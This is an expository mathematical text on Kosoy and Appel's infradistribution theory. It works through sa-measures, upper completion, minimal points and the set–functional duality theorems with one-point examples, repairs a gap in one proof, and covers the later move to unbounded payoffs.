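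In the example, a linear functional φ has the form φ(m, b) = αm + βb. It is non-negative on the whole wedge exactly when it is non-negative at (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so α ≥ 0 and β ≥ α. Dividing by β gives the value mt + b, where t = α/β is between 0 and 1. The upper limit on t comes from the pair (−1, 1), which is not an a-measure. If φ had to be non-negative only on a-measures, t could be any non-negative number, and β could be 0.

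### Upper completion adds everything it can

By Proposition 2, a pair belongs to the upper completion of a nonempty closed convex set B of sa-measures exactly when its value for every f in C(X,[0,1]) is at least h(f), where h is the expectation functional of B. Every pair in the upper completion meets this condition, because adding an sa-measure never lowers a value. For the converse, suppose M is outside the upper completion. By Hahn–Banach separation, some continuous linear functional φ has a lower value at M than its infimum over the upper completion. This φ must be positive. If it were negative at some sa-measure M*, adding a large enough multiple of M* to a pair in B would give a member of the upper completion where φ is below φ(M), a contradiction. By Theorem 1, φ is then a positive multiple of the value for some payoff function f, so the value of M for f is below h(f).

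The separation step requires the completed set to be closed, but the sum of two closed sets may not be closed. For example, in the plane, the region on or above the curve y = 1/x for x > 0 is closed, and so is the x-axis. Their sum is the set of all points with y > 0, which is not closed because it excludes its boundary.

Kosoy and Appel rule this out by bounding the two parts of each sum. If (m, b) is the sum of two sa-measures, their b terms are non-negative and add up to b. Neither part's negative mass can exceed its b term, so their positive masses add up to at most m⁺(1) + b. All these quantities stay bounded along a convergent sequence of sums. Sa-measures with bounded b and bounded positive mass form a compact set, so both parts converge along some subsequence. One limit is in B, the other is an sa-measure, and their sum is the limit of the original sequence.

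### Minimal points

A minimal point of B is a pair in B that does not equal another pair in B plus a nonzero sa-measure. In the example, the minimal points form the segment from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Any pair further along the lower edge is (2, 0) plus a multiple of (1, 0), and any pair further along the upper-left edge is (0.5, 0.5) plus a multiple of (−1, 1). Pairs on the segment are minimal because their value at t = 1/3 is 2/3, the lowest in the region. Every nonzero sa-measure has a positive value there, so subtracting one from a pair on the segment would give a pair outside the region.

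By Theorem 2, every nonempty closed set of sa-measures has minimal points, and every pair in the set is a minimal point plus an sa-measure (possibly zero). A pair M′ is lower than M if M is M′ plus a nonzero sa-measure. For any M in B, M and the pairs of B lower than it form a compact set, by the same bounds as before. For M = (1, 1) in the example, this set is the quadrilateral with corners (2, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It contains the whole segment of minimal points, so many minimal points can be lower than the same pair.

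Kosoy and Appel finish the proof with Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. A chain is a family of pairs in which one of any two is lower than the other. The compact sets belonging to a chain's members are nested, so they have a pair in common, and no member of the chain is lower than that pair. By Zorn's lemma, there is then a minimal point at or below any M.

They suspected that the proof could avoid the full axiom of choice, and the constant payoff ½ gives a way to do this. The value of an sa-measure at this payoff is m⁺(1)/2 + m⁻(1)/2 + b. Since m⁻(1) ≥ −b, this is at least (m⁺(1) + b)/2, which is positive unless the pair is zero. The compact set for M contains a pair with the smallest value at this payoff. That pair is minimal, because any lower pair in B would have a strictly smaller value. For M = (1, 1), this method gives (0.5, 0.5), whose value at t = ½ is 0.75.

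Theorem 2 also shows that the minimal points determine every expectation. Every pair in B has a minimal point at or below it, and that point's value is no higher for any payoff, so the infimum over the minimal points equals the infimum over all of B.

Aryal and colleagues use this to store infradistributions on a computer. Their reinforcement-learning agent, built for problems with finitely many outcomes, keeps only the extremal minimal points, which are not mixtures of other minimal points. In the one-point example, these are the two starting pairs. Before renormalisation, the agent's update is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners. A finite list cannot represent every belief exactly. For example, the relative-entropy functional −ln P(e^(−f)) has infinitely many extremal minimal points even when P is a fair coin, because the penalty curve has no straight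 pieces.

### Different canonical sets disagree on some payoff

The canonical form of a set is the upper completion of its closed convex hull. It has the same expectations as the original set. The remaining step is to show that different canonical sets have different expectation functionals.

By Theorem 3, if two nonempty closed convex sets A and B have different minimal points, then some payoff f in C(X,[0,1]) has different expectations under A and B. The sets need not be upper complete. The proof uses two facts: upper completion doesn't change a set's minimal points, and completing the minimal points alone gives the same result as completing the whole set. If every minimal point of A were in the upper completion of B, and vice versa, each completion would contain the other. The completions would then be equal, so A and B would have the same minimal points, which contradicts the assumption.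 So at least one minimal point, say of B, is outside the upper completion of A. By Proposition 2, its value for some f is below the expectation of f under A. The expectation of f under B is no higher than that value, so the two expectations differ.

An upper-complete set is the upper completion of its minimal points, so two different upper-complete sets have different minimal points. It follows that two different nonempty, closed, convex, upper-complete sets have different expectations for some payoff (Corollary 1).

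Replacing (0.5, 0.5) with (0, 1) in the starting set shows this in the plane. The new functional is the smaller of 2t and 1, which agrees with h up to t = 1/3 and at t = 1. The new completed set has the edge m + 2b = 2 between its two corners, and (0.5, 0.5) falls below it. The condition m + 2b ≥ 2 comes from the payoff t = ½, where the new expectation is 1 and the old one is 0.75.

Set optimisation, which studies functions whose values are sets, already had a more general result. *Continuity of Convex Set-valued Maps and a Fundamental Duality Formula for Set-valued Optimization* (2011) considers a fixed closed convex cone C and closed sets that stay the same when members of C are added to them. If such a set is also convex, it is determined by its infima under the linear functionals that are non-negative on C. *A Minty variational principle for set optimization* (2014) gives the reason: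 only functionals with the right sign on C can define half-spaces that contain such a set. Corollary 1 follows by taking the sa-measures as C and using Theorem 1 to identify the functionals with payoffs. Kosoy and Appel were therefore right to guess that more general versions existed. The part specific to their theory is the choice of a cone that matches payoffs between 0 and 1.

### Why a-measures were not enough

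The full definition of an infradistribution also requires every minimal point to be an a-measure. Since only minimal points affect expectations, a reader asked why Kosoy and Appel did not use a-measures from the start.

Appel replied that adding an sa-measure to an a-measure can produce another a-measure that is at least as good for every payoff but cannot be reached by adding an a-measure. For example, getting from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) requires adding (−0.5, 0.5), which has negative mass. If upper completion could add only a-measures, the completed segment would contain no pair with m below 0.5, so it would exclude (0, 1). Including (0, 1) and completing again would then give a larger set with the same h, so Corollary 1 would fail.

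Another option is to complete with sa-measures and then discard every pair with negative mass, as Kosoy and Appel do in their work on belief functions, which assign a set of pairs to each policy of an agent. The resulting set does not match the convex conjugate formula, which also returns the discarded pairs. In the example, with h equal to −∞ outside [0, 1], the least b for m = −1 is the supremum of h(t) + t, which is 2, so the conjugate includes the pair (−1, 2).

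Completing with a-measures works if payoffs can be any non-negative numbers. At t = 2 the starting pairs have values 4 and 1.5, while (0, 1) still has value 1, so including it would change an expectation, and the completion correctly omits it. Appel objected to this alternative because of normalisation. When payoffs stop at 1, the constant 1 is the best possible payoff, so it is a natural choice for fixing the scale. With no upper limit, one could just as well require h(10) = 10, and the example would fail that test because its h(10) is 5.5. Appel recalled that the two of them had changed their minds about three times over which completion to use. They later switched to payoffs of any sign and size, for which upper completion only has to raise b.

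## The first theorem and its proof

By Corollary 1, no two canonical sets share an expectation functional. Theorems 4 and 5 of the August 2020 version identify which functionals come from infradistributions. An infradistribution must meet three conditions besides being nonempty, closed, convex and upper complete.

### The remaining conditions on the set

One condition is that every minimal point is an a-measure. Another limits the mass of the minimal points, and it has a strong and a weak form. The strong form requires the same upper bound on the mass λ of every minimal point (λμ, b). The weak form requires the expectation functional h to be uniformly continuous on C(X,[0,1]). This means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two payoff functions within δ of each other have expectations within ε of each other.

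The last condition is normalisation, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. A minimal point assigns the value b to the payoff 0 and λ + b to the payoff 1. Normalisation therefore means that, over the minimal points, the infimum of b is 0 and the infimum of λ + b is 1.

An infradistribution is a set that meets all these conditions, with the weak bound on mass. If it also meets the strong bound, Kosoy and Appel call it a bounded infradistribution. A set that meets every condition except normalisation is an inframeasure.

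The strong bound mentions only λ, but it limits b as well. Suppose no minimal point has mass above L, and fix one minimal point (λμ, b). If another minimal point (λ′μ′, b′) had b′ > b + L, we could write it as

(λ′μ′, b′) = (λμ, b) + (−λμ, L) + (λ′μ′, b′ − b − L).

The last two pairs are sa-measures and the final one is nonzero, so (λ′μ′, b′) would not be minimal. Because λ and b are both bounded, the minimal points lie in a compact set. Kosoy and Appel did not consider the strong bound essential, but they use this compactness in many later proofs.

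### The two theorems

Theorem 4 goes from sets to functionals. Let H be an infradistribution, and let h(f) be the infimum of m(f) + b over the pairs in H. Then:

- h is concave, monotone and uniformly continuous on C(X,[0,1]);
- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1;
- h(f) = −∞ for every f in C(X) that takes a value outside [0,1].

If H is a bounded infradistribution, h is also Lipschitz on C(X,[0,1]).

Theorem 5 goes the other way. Suppose h has the properties just listed, and define h′ by h′(−f) = −h(f). Then the set

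H = {(m, b) : b ≥ (h′)*(m)}

is an infradistribution, where (h′)* is the convex conjugate of h′. It is bounded if h is Lipschitz. Going from a set to its functional and back gives the same set, and going from a functional to its set and back gives the same functional.

The conjugate (h′)*(m) is the least b for m, as in the older duality theorems. Payoffs outside [0,1] drop out of the supremum because h is −∞ there, so

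b(m) = the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over f in C(X,[0,1]).

Together the theorems give a dictionary:

| Condition on the set H | Property of the functional h |
|---|---|
| Convex | Concave |
| Upper complete | −∞ for payoffs that leave [0,1] |
| Every minimal point is an a-measure | Monotone on C(X,[0,1]) |
| No minimal point has mass above L | Lipschitz with constant at most L |
| Weak bound on the minimal points | Uniformly continuous |
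| Infimum of b is 0, infimum of λ + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |

Concavity is immediate, because the infimum of any collection of affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) is concave, even if the collection isn't convex. H must be convex for the conjugate formula to recover it from the functional, since the formula always produces a convex set. The weak bound corresponds to uniform continuity by definition. Most of the proof deals with monotonicity and the Lipschitz constant.

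### Recovering the set for the one-point example

On the one-point space, the pairs (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) gave h(t) = the smaller of 2t and (t + 1)/2. To recover the set from h alone, we need the supremum of h(t) − mt for each m. This expression is linear in t between 0 and 1/3 and again between 1/3 and 1, so its largest value is at t = 0, t = 1/3 or t = 1. Therefore

b(m) = the largest of 0, (2 − m)/3 and 1 − m.

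| m | At t = 0 | At t = 1/3 | At t = 1 | Least b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.333 | −2 | 0 |

The lower boundary of the set has corners at m = 0.5 and m = 2, where two of the three expressions tie for the largest. These corners are the two starting pairs, and the region on or above the boundary is the upper completion of the segment between them.

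To recover h(0.5) from b, we minimise 0.5m + b(m) over m. The sum falls until m = 0.5 and rises afterwards, so its infimum is its value there, 0.75, which equals h(0.5). At t = 2, the sum for m below 0.5 is 2m + 1 − m = 1 + m. This is unbounded below, so the infimum is −∞, the value of h outside [0,1].

### Functionals that break a condition

Let h(t) be the smaller of 3t and 2 − t. This function is concave and Lipschitz, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but it is not monotone because it rises to 1.5 at t = 1/2 and then falls. For a given m, the least b is the largest of 0, 1.5 − m/2 and 1 − m, and the minimal points form the segment from (3, 0) to (−1, 2). The pair (−1, 2) has the value 2 − t, which is the worst case when t is at least 1/2, so in that range a larger payoff leaves the agent worse off. All the other conditions on the set still hold.

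With more than one outcome, the set of a functional that isn't monotone can contain points that are not sa-measures. For a coin, let h(f) = 2f(H) − f(T). This is linear, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but not monotone. Its set contains the pair with weight 2 on heads, weight −1 on tails and b = 0, which is not an sa-measure.

The square root, h(t) = √t, is concave and monotone with the right values at 0 and 1. It is also uniformly continuous, since √s and √t never differ by more than the square root of |s − t|. But it is not Lipschitz, because going from 0 to t changes h by 1/√t times as much as it changes the payoff, and this ratio has no upper limit. To find the least b, maximise √t − mt. If m is at least 1/2, the maximum is at t = 1/(4m²) and equals 1/(4m). If m is smaller, the maximum is at t = 1 and equals 1 − m. The minimal points are therefore the pairs

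(m, 1/(4m)) for m ≥ 1/2.

Their mass is unbounded. The pair with m = 100 has b = 0.0025 and is the worst case for the payoff t = 1/40,000, where its value is 0.005. No pair in the set has b = 0, so h(0) = 0 is an infimum that no pair attains. In a bounded infradistribution, some minimal point attains the infimum because the minimal points lie in a compact set.

The last example, h(t) = 0.2 + 0.5t, breaks only normalisation, since h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = 0.7. Its one minimal point is (0.5, 0.2). Kosoy and Appel turn an inframeasure into an infradistribution by replacing every pair (m, b) with

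(m, b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)).

On the functional side, h(f) becomes (h(f) − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)). In this example, the minimal point becomes (0.5, 0)/0.5 = (1, 0), and the functional becomes h(t) = t. The subtraction removes as much guaranteed utility as possible without making b negative at any minimal point, and the division restores the scale. This is the same as shifting and stretching a utility function to fill the range from 0 to 1.

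The formula fails when h(0) = h(1) because it divides by zero. By monotonicity, every expectation then lies between h(0) and h(1), so h is a constant c. The set is the upper completion of (0, c), and this pair is its only minimal point. In the worst case, the agent receives c whatever the payoffs are. Kosoy and Appel compare this failure to conditioning on an event of probability zero in Bayesian statistics.

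Renormalisation is one reason to exclude negative mass from the minimal points. A set whose only minimal point is (−0.5, 0.8) has h(0) = 0.8 and h(1) = 0.3, so the formula would divide by h(1) − h(0) = −0.5 and turn the set upside down.

### From the set to the functional and back

The proof of Theorem 4 starts with an infradistribution H. Normalisation and uniform continuity carry over directly from H to its expectation functional, and concavity is automatic. For monotonicity, it is enough to take the infimum over the minimal points, which gives the same expectations as the whole set. Each minimal point is an a-measure, so raising the payoff cannot lower the value at any of these points or, therefore, the infimum.

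Upper completeness makes the expectation of f equal to −∞ when f takes a value outside [0, 1]. Suppose f(x) > 1 at some outcome x, and let δₓ be the distribution that puts all its weight on x. Adding c copies of the sa-measure (−δₓ, 1) to any pair in H gives another pair in H. This changes the pair's value for f by c·(1 − f(x)), which is negative and falls without limit as c grows. If f(x) < 0 instead, adding c copies of (δₓ, 0) has the same effect.

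To prove the Lipschitz property, suppose every minimal point has mass at most L. If two payoff functions differ by at most d at every outcome, then the values a minimal point assigns to them differ by at most L·d. Taking the infimum over minimal points preserves this bound, so L is a Lipschitz constant for h.

It remains to recover H from h. By Proposition 2, an upper-complete H contains exactly the pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f in C(X,[0,1]). These are the pairs with b ≥ b(m), so H is the set given by the conjugate formula.

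### From the functional to the set and back

Now suppose a functional h has the properties in Theorem 5, and let H be the set from the formula. For a given m, the smallest b among the pairs (m, b) in H is b(m), so the worst-case value of f over H is the infimum of m(f) + b(m) over all signed measures m. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, this infimum equals h(f), provided that the region on or below the graph of h is convex and closed. The region is convex because h is concave, and it is closed because h is continuous on the closed set C(X,[0,1]) and equals −∞ everywhere else.

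Without continuity, going from a functional to its set and back can change the functional. On the one-point space, let h(0) = 0 and h(t) = (t + 1)/2 for every t > 0. This h is concave, monotone and normalised, but it jumps at 0. The least b allowed for a given m is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − m, so the set is the upper completion of (0.5, 0.5). The expectation of the payoff 0 under that set is 0.5, whereas h(0) = 0.

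Monotonicity plays no part in this step, and the non-monotone example above also survives the round trip. What remains is to check that H meets the conditions for an infradistribution. Most of them are quick:

- The pair (0, 1) is in H, because h never exceeds h(1) = 1. So H is nonempty.
- Each payoff function f contributes the half-space m(f) + b ≥ h(f). H is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is closed and convex.
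- Adding an sa-measure to a pair never lowers its value for a payoff in C(X,[0,1]), so the new pair satisfies the same inequalities. H is therefore upper complete.
- Every pair in H is an sa-measure. Since h(f) ≥ h(0) = 0, each pair has m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1]), and only sa-measures have this property.
- The expectation functional of H is h again, so H inherits normalisation and uniform continuity.

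The two remaining conditions are that the minimal points are a-measures and that the Lipschitz constant bounds their mass. Kosoy and Appel described both as nightmares to prove.

### Removing negative mass

For both conditions, it helps to treat a pair (m, b) as the affine function φ(f) = m(f) + b. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous affine function on C(X) has this form. A pair belongs to H exactly when the graph of φ lies on or above the graph of h. A pair in H fails to be minimal exactly when some other affine function ψ satisfies h ≤ ψ ≤ φ on C(X,[0,1]). Then φ − ψ is at least 0 for every payoff, so φ is the sum of ψ and a nonzero sa-measure.

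A pair is an a-measure when φ is monotone and φ(0) is at least 0. So suppose (m, b) is in H and m has some negative mass. We need a monotone ψ that lies between h and φ. Kosoy and Appel delete the negative part of m and charge its whole mass to b:

ψ(f) = m⁺(f) + b + m⁻(1).

The constant b + m⁻(1) is at least 0 because (m, b) is an sa-measure, so ψ comes from an a-measure. Also, ψ lies on or below φ because f is at most 1, so m⁻(1) ≤ m⁻(f).

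To see that ψ lies above h, choose a payoff function g that is close to 1 where m is negative and close to 0 elsewhere, so that m(g) is within ε of m⁻(1). Let f ∨ g be the payoff that takes the larger of f and g at each outcome. Then

ψ(f) + ε ≥ m⁺(f) + m⁺(g) + m⁻(g) + b ≥ m(f ∨ g) + b ≥ h(f ∨ g) ≥ h(f).

The first inequality comes from the choice of g. The second holds because f + g ≥ f ∨ g ≥ g and m⁻ has only negative weight. The third holds because (m, b) is in H, and the last because h is monotone. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, ψ(f) ≥ h(f). So ψ lies between h and φ, and (m, b) was not minimal.

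In the running example, this replaces the pair (−1, 2) with (0, 1), which is in the set. When h(t) is instead the smaller of 3t and 2 − t, the replacement is again (0, 1), but h(1/2) = 1.5 is greater than 1, so (0, 1) is outside the set and (−1, 2) stays minimal. The payoff g is 1 here, and the chain fails at its last step because h(1) is less than h(1/2).

### Steep pairs are not minimal

Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L and a pair in H has mass above L. The pair's affine function φ rises by more than L between the payoffs 0 and 1, so it is steeper than h can be. A flatter function ψ should fit between h and φ, and Kosoy and Appel use Hahn–Banach separation to find it.

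They pick a payoff f* where φ and h have the same value. Above this meeting point they place an open cone of slope L, made up of all points (f, y) with

y > h(f*) + L·d(f, f*),

where d is the distance between payoff functions. An affine function through the tip stays out of the cone only if its slope is at most L in every direction. They then take the convex hull of this cone and the region above φ (for payoffs strictly between 0 and 1), and show that the hull does not meet the region on or below h.

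A point in the hull is a mixture of a point P above φ and a point Q in the cone. Replacing Q with the tip of the cone, in the same proportions, gives a point above φ, and so above h. The line from there to the original point rises with a slope greater than L. Since h rises with a slope of at most L, the original point is also above h.

A hyperplane therefore separates the hull from the region on or below h. It is the graph of an affine function ψ with slope at most L and h ≤ ψ ≤ φ on C(X,[0,1]). Since φ has slope greater than L, ψ differs from φ, so the pair was not minimal.

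This argument is incomplete because f* may not exist. Kosoy and Appel reason that if φ never touched h, one could lower b until it did. That is correct for finitely many outcomes, where C(X,[0,1]) is compact and the difference between φ and h has a smallest value. With infinitely many outcomes, the difference can get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

For example, let X be [0,1] and let h(f) be the integral of 2f(x) − f(x)². This functional meets every condition of Theorem 5, with Lipschitz constant 2. Let m have density 0.5 on the left half of the interval and 1.5 on the right half. The payoff that maximises 2f − f² minus the density times f at each point is 0.75 on the left and 0.25 on the right, which gives a least b of 0.3125. This payoff jumps in the middle, so it is not in C(X,[0,1]). Continuous payoffs with values between 0.25 and 0.75 can approximate it, and as they do,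 the gap between φ and h approaches 0 but never reaches it.

Yet the pair (m, 0.3125) is minimal. For all payoffs between 0.25 and 0.75, the value of a nonzero sa-measure (n, c) is at least (n⁺(1) + c)/4, which is positive and does not depend on the payoff. Subtracting (n, c) from the pair would therefore make φ less than h at some of the approximating payoffs.

The theorem is still true, and a small change repairs the proof. Instead of one cone at a meeting point, place a cone of slope L on every point of the graph of φ above C(X,[0,1]). The lower boundary of all these cones together is the function

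k(f) = the infimum of φ(g) + L·d(f, g) over g in C(X,[0,1]).

This function is convex, finite on all of C(X) and Lipschitz with constant L. Taking g = f shows that it is at most φ on C(X,[0,1]). It is also at least h there, since φ(g) + L·d(f, g) ≥ h(g) + L·d(f, g) ≥ h(f).

The region strictly above k is open and convex, and it does not meet the region on or below h, so some hyperplane separates them. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because k is finite on all of C(X). So it is the graph of an affine function ψ with h ≤ ψ ≤ k. Since k grows by at most L per unit of distance, the linear part of ψ can't grow faster, so its value at the constant payoff 1 is at most L. If the original pair is minimal, ψ must equal φ, so the mass of the pair is at most L.

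In the running example, h has Lipschitz constant 2, and the set contains the pair (3, 0), which corresponds to φ(t) = 3t. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the cones give k(t) = 2t. The only affine function between h and k is 2t, which corresponds to the minimal point (2, 0).

Together with the easy half in Theorem 4, this shows that the Lipschitz constant of h equals the least upper bound on the mass of the minimal points. For an infradistribution, this constant is at least 1, because h is 0 at the constant payoff 0 and 1 at the constant payoff 1.

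### Why uniform continuity was enough

A Lipschitz condition would have been simpler to state and would have kept the minimal points in a compact set. Kosoy and Appel kept the weaker condition because the Lipschitz property can fail in the limit. They measure the distance between two infradistributions by the largest difference between their expectations over all payoffs in C(X,[0,1]). Under this distance, the space of bounded infradistributions is not complete, meaning that the members of a sequence can get arbitrarily close to one another without the sequence having a limit in the space.

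On the one-point space, let hₙ(t) be the smaller of nt and √t. Each hₙ is concave, monotone and normalised, with Lipschitz constant n. It differs from √t only for payoffs below 1/n², and by at most 1/(4n), so the sequence converges uniformly to √t, which is not Lipschitz.

Uniform limits preserve uniform continuity. If hₙ is within ε/3 of h for every payoff, and the values of hₙ at any two payoffs within δ of each other are within ε/3, then the values of h at those payoffs are within ε. Uniform limits also preserve concavity, monotonicity and normalisation, so if each hₙ is the functional of an infradistribution, then h is too, by Theorem 5.

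The same problem arises when an agent has a prior over countably many hypotheses, each an infradistribution, and averages their functionals. For example, the i-th functional could be min(4ⁱt, 1), with weight 1/2ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each functional is Lipschitz, but near t = 0 the i-th one adds a slope of 2ⁱ to the average, so the slope of the average is unbounded. The average is still uniformly continuous, because all expectations lie between 0 and 1 and the later hypotheses together have almost no weight.

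The weak bound holds exactly when, for every ε, there is a mass limit such that the minimal points within that limit give every expectation to within ε. In that case, h is a uniform limit of Lipschitz functions and therefore uniformly continuous.

For the converse, suppose payoffs within δ of each other have expectations within ε. For any payoff f, a cone of slope 1/δ with its tip at height h(f) + ε lies above the graph of h, because h rises by at most ε within distance δ of f, and beyond that distance the cone has risen by at least 1, the largest possible value of h. Separating the cone from h gives a pair (m, b) in H whose mass is at most 1/δ and whose value for f is at most h(f) + ε. Some minimal point lies at or below this pair. The minimal point's value for f is no higher than the pair's, and its mass is greater by at most b, which is bounded in terms of δ and ε alone.

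For the square root, the minimal points with mass up to 25 give every expectation to within 0.01. Minimal points with greater mass affect the expectation only for payoffs below 0.0004. Without them, the expectation of the payoff 0 would be 0.01 instead of 0.

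## From payoffs between 0 and 1 to all bounded payoffs

Much of the difficulty in the first proof came from restricting payoffs to values between 0 and 1. In December 2020 Kosoy and Appel removed this restriction by defining infradistribution functionals on all bounded continuous functions. They also extended the theory to non-compact spaces, but that change is separate, and X stays compact here. Every continuous function on a compact space is bounded, so the new domain is all of C(X).

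### The new definitions

A functional h from C(X) to the real numbers is now an infradistribution if it is concave, monotone and Lipschitz, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. It is finite everywhere, so the convention that h is −∞ outside [0,1] disappears. (Spaces that are not compact need one more condition, compact almost-support.)

On the other side of the duality, an infradistribution is a set H of a-measures with these properties:

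- H is closed and convex.
- If (m, b) is in H, so is every pair (m, b′) with b′ > b.
- The masses of all the members have a common upper bound.
- Some member has b = 0, some member has λ + b = 1, and no member has λ + b below 1.

The formulas connecting the two forms are the same as before, except that f now ranges over all of C(X).

In the first version, only the minimal points had to be a-measures of limited mass. Upper completion always added signed measures and pairs of very large mass to the set. Now every member of the set must be an a-measure of limited mass.

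### Why Kosoy and Appel made the change

One reason for the change was that probability theory often deals with quantities outside the range from 0 to 1, and a theory meant to replace it should handle them too. For example, a bet on the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7 might win 1 on heads and lose 1 on tails. The new functional gives the bet's value directly, as the smaller of 0.4 − 0.6 and 0.7 − 0.3, which is −0.2. Under the old definition, one first had to turn the bet into a payoff between 0 and 1. Adding 1 and halving gives the heads ticket, worth 0.4, and doubling that value and subtracting 1 gives −0.2 again.

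Rescaling a payoff to lie between 0 and 1, evaluating it, and then undoing the rescaling gives the correct value for the coin, but not for every belief. One counterexample is the functional h(t) = min(2t, (t + 1)/2) on the one-point space, for which h(−1) = −2. Adding 1 to the payoff −1 and halving the result gives 0, and h(0) = 0. Doubling this value and subtracting 1 gives −1 instead of −2.

The second reason was technical convenience. For signed measures, convergence in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance does not imply weak convergence. This distance compares two measures by the largest difference in their expectations over payoffs between −1 and 1 with slope at most 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, let mₙ put weight n on the point 1/n² and weight −n on the point 0. A payoff f with slope at most 1 changes by at most 1/n² between these points, so mₙ(f) is at most 1/n and the distance from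 mₙ to the zero measure shrinks to 0. But the continuous payoff √x has mₙ(√x) = n · (1/n) = 1 for every n, so the sequence does not converge weakly to zero. For non-negative measures, convergence in this distance is equivalent to weak convergence, because the expectation of the constant payoff 1 is the total mass, which therefore stays bounded along a convergent sequence.

Kosoy and Appel say that by far the most important reason for the change was that the new functionals work better with other constructions, such as the supremum of two beliefs and the free product, which builds a joint belief about two quantities from a separate belief about each. They also wanted the infradistributions on X to form a Polish space themselves, which means roughly that sequences that ought to converge do, and that some countable collection of members approximates all the others. Appel gave up on the old version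 after trying for a month to make it work well in these respects.

Later results make the last of these advantages look smaller when X is compact. For functionals with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and a somewhat looser normalisation, Appel proved that both kinds of payoff give a compact Polish space. For non-compact X, Appel proved the result for unrestricted payoffs but assumed an extra condition for payoffs between 0 and 1.

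### Upper completion only raises b

Upper completion still adds pairs whose value is at least 0 for every payoff, but far fewer pairs now qualify.

Suppose m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X). For any f in C(X) and any real number c, cf is also in C(X), so c·m(f) + b ≥ 0. This can hold for every c only if m(f) = 0. Therefore m is the zero measure, and the condition reduces to b ≥ 0. The pairs we can add are exactly (0, b) with b ≥ 0.

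The more payoffs the theory allows, the fewer pairs pass the test:

| Payoffs allowed | Pairs that lower no value | On the one-point space |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | sa-measures | Wedge between the rays through (1, 0) and (−1, 1) |
| Any non-negative payoff | a-measures | Quarter-plane with m ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 |
| Any payoff | (0, b) with b ≥ 0 | Vertical ray upwards from the origin |

Several steps that took work in the first version become easy. For example, to show that the upper completion of a closed set is closed, Kosoy and Appel had to bound the positive and negative masses of both parts of a sum. Now the added part has no measure component. If the pairs (mₙ, bₙ + cₙ) converge, with (mₙ, bₙ) in a closed set of a-measures and cₙ ≥ 0, then the measures mₙ converge. The numbers bₙ and cₙ are non-negative and their sum is bounded, so both converge along a subsequence.

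Minimal points also become simple. A pair is minimal if lowering its b would take it out of the set. We can find a minimal point below any given pair by keeping m fixed and lowering b to the smallest value that keeps the pair in the set, which is at least 0. This requires neither Zorn's lemma nor the trick with the constant payoff ½. Each measure in the set has exactly one minimal point, (m, b(m)), so the minimal points form the graph of the convex conjugate.

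It remains to check that a pair M = (m₀, b₀) outside a set H of the new kind has a value below h(f) for some payoff f. Kosoy and Appel left this to the reader. By Hahn–Banach separation, there are a function f and a number β such that

m₀(f) + βb₀ < the infimum of m(f) + βb over H.

The number β cannot be negative, because b can grow without limit in H and the infimum would be −∞. If β is positive, dividing by it shows that the payoff f/β separates M from H. In the first version β could not be 0, but now it can. If β is 0, m₀(f) is lower than m(f) by at least some gap d > 0 for every member of H. Since every member of H has b ≥ 0, its value for the payoff af is at least m₀(af) + a·d, which is greater than m₀(af) + b₀ when a is large enough that a·d > b₀. The payoff af then separates M from H.

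### The one-point example again

The functional h(t) = the smaller of 2t and (t + 1)/2 came from the pairs (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The supremum of h(t) − mt over all real t determines the new set. If m is below 0.5, h(t) − mt grows without limit as t increases. If m is above 2, it grows without limit as t goes to −∞. For m from 0.5 to 2, the supremum is (2 − m)/3, reached at the kink t = 1/3.

| m | Least b, payoffs from 0 to 1 | Least b, all payoffs |
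|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | none |
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | none |

The old set was an unbounded region with edges extending to the right and to the upper left. The new one is the vertical strip above the segment from (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The segment is the set of minimal points under both definitions.

### An affine function that must cross h

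The hard part of the first proof was showing that the minimal points have no negative mass and that their mass is at most the Lipschitz constant of h. One short argument now proves both. As before, a pair (m, b) in H corresponds to an affine function φ(f) = m(f) + b that lies on or above h. If m had negative mass anywhere, or if its mass exceeded the Lipschitz constant, we could change f enough to make φ(f) less than h(f), which is a contradiction.

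Suppose m has some negative mass. Then m(f) < 0 for some payoff f ≥ 0. As in the older duality theorems, φ(cf) = b + c·m(f) is negative for large enough c, but h(cf) ≥ 0 by monotonicity, so (m, b) is not in H.

Now suppose that h has Lipschitz constant L and that m has mass λ > L. At the constant payoff −c, φ equals b − λc and h is at least −Lc, so φ is below h when c > b/(λ − L).

Two pairs from the one-point space show why this fails when payoffs stay between 0 and 1. The pair (−1, 5) has the value 5 − t, which is at least 4 on [0,1], while h is at most 1 there. The two graphs meet only at t = 3, where both equal 2, and beyond that point the pair's value is lower than h. The pair (3, 1) is too steep. Its value is 3t + 1, which is at least 1 on [0,1] and equals h at t = −1, where both are −2. The first version had to include both pairs in the set and then prove that neither was minimal.

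The new argument also needs no payoff where φ and h touch, so it avoids the gap in the original cone argument.

The rest of the proof largely follows the old one, with fewer steps. The functional defined by a set is monotone because every member of the set is an a-measure, and the Lipschitz bound follows as before. In the other direction, h is concave and continuous on all of C(X), so the Fenchel–Moreau theorem recovers it from its conjugate.

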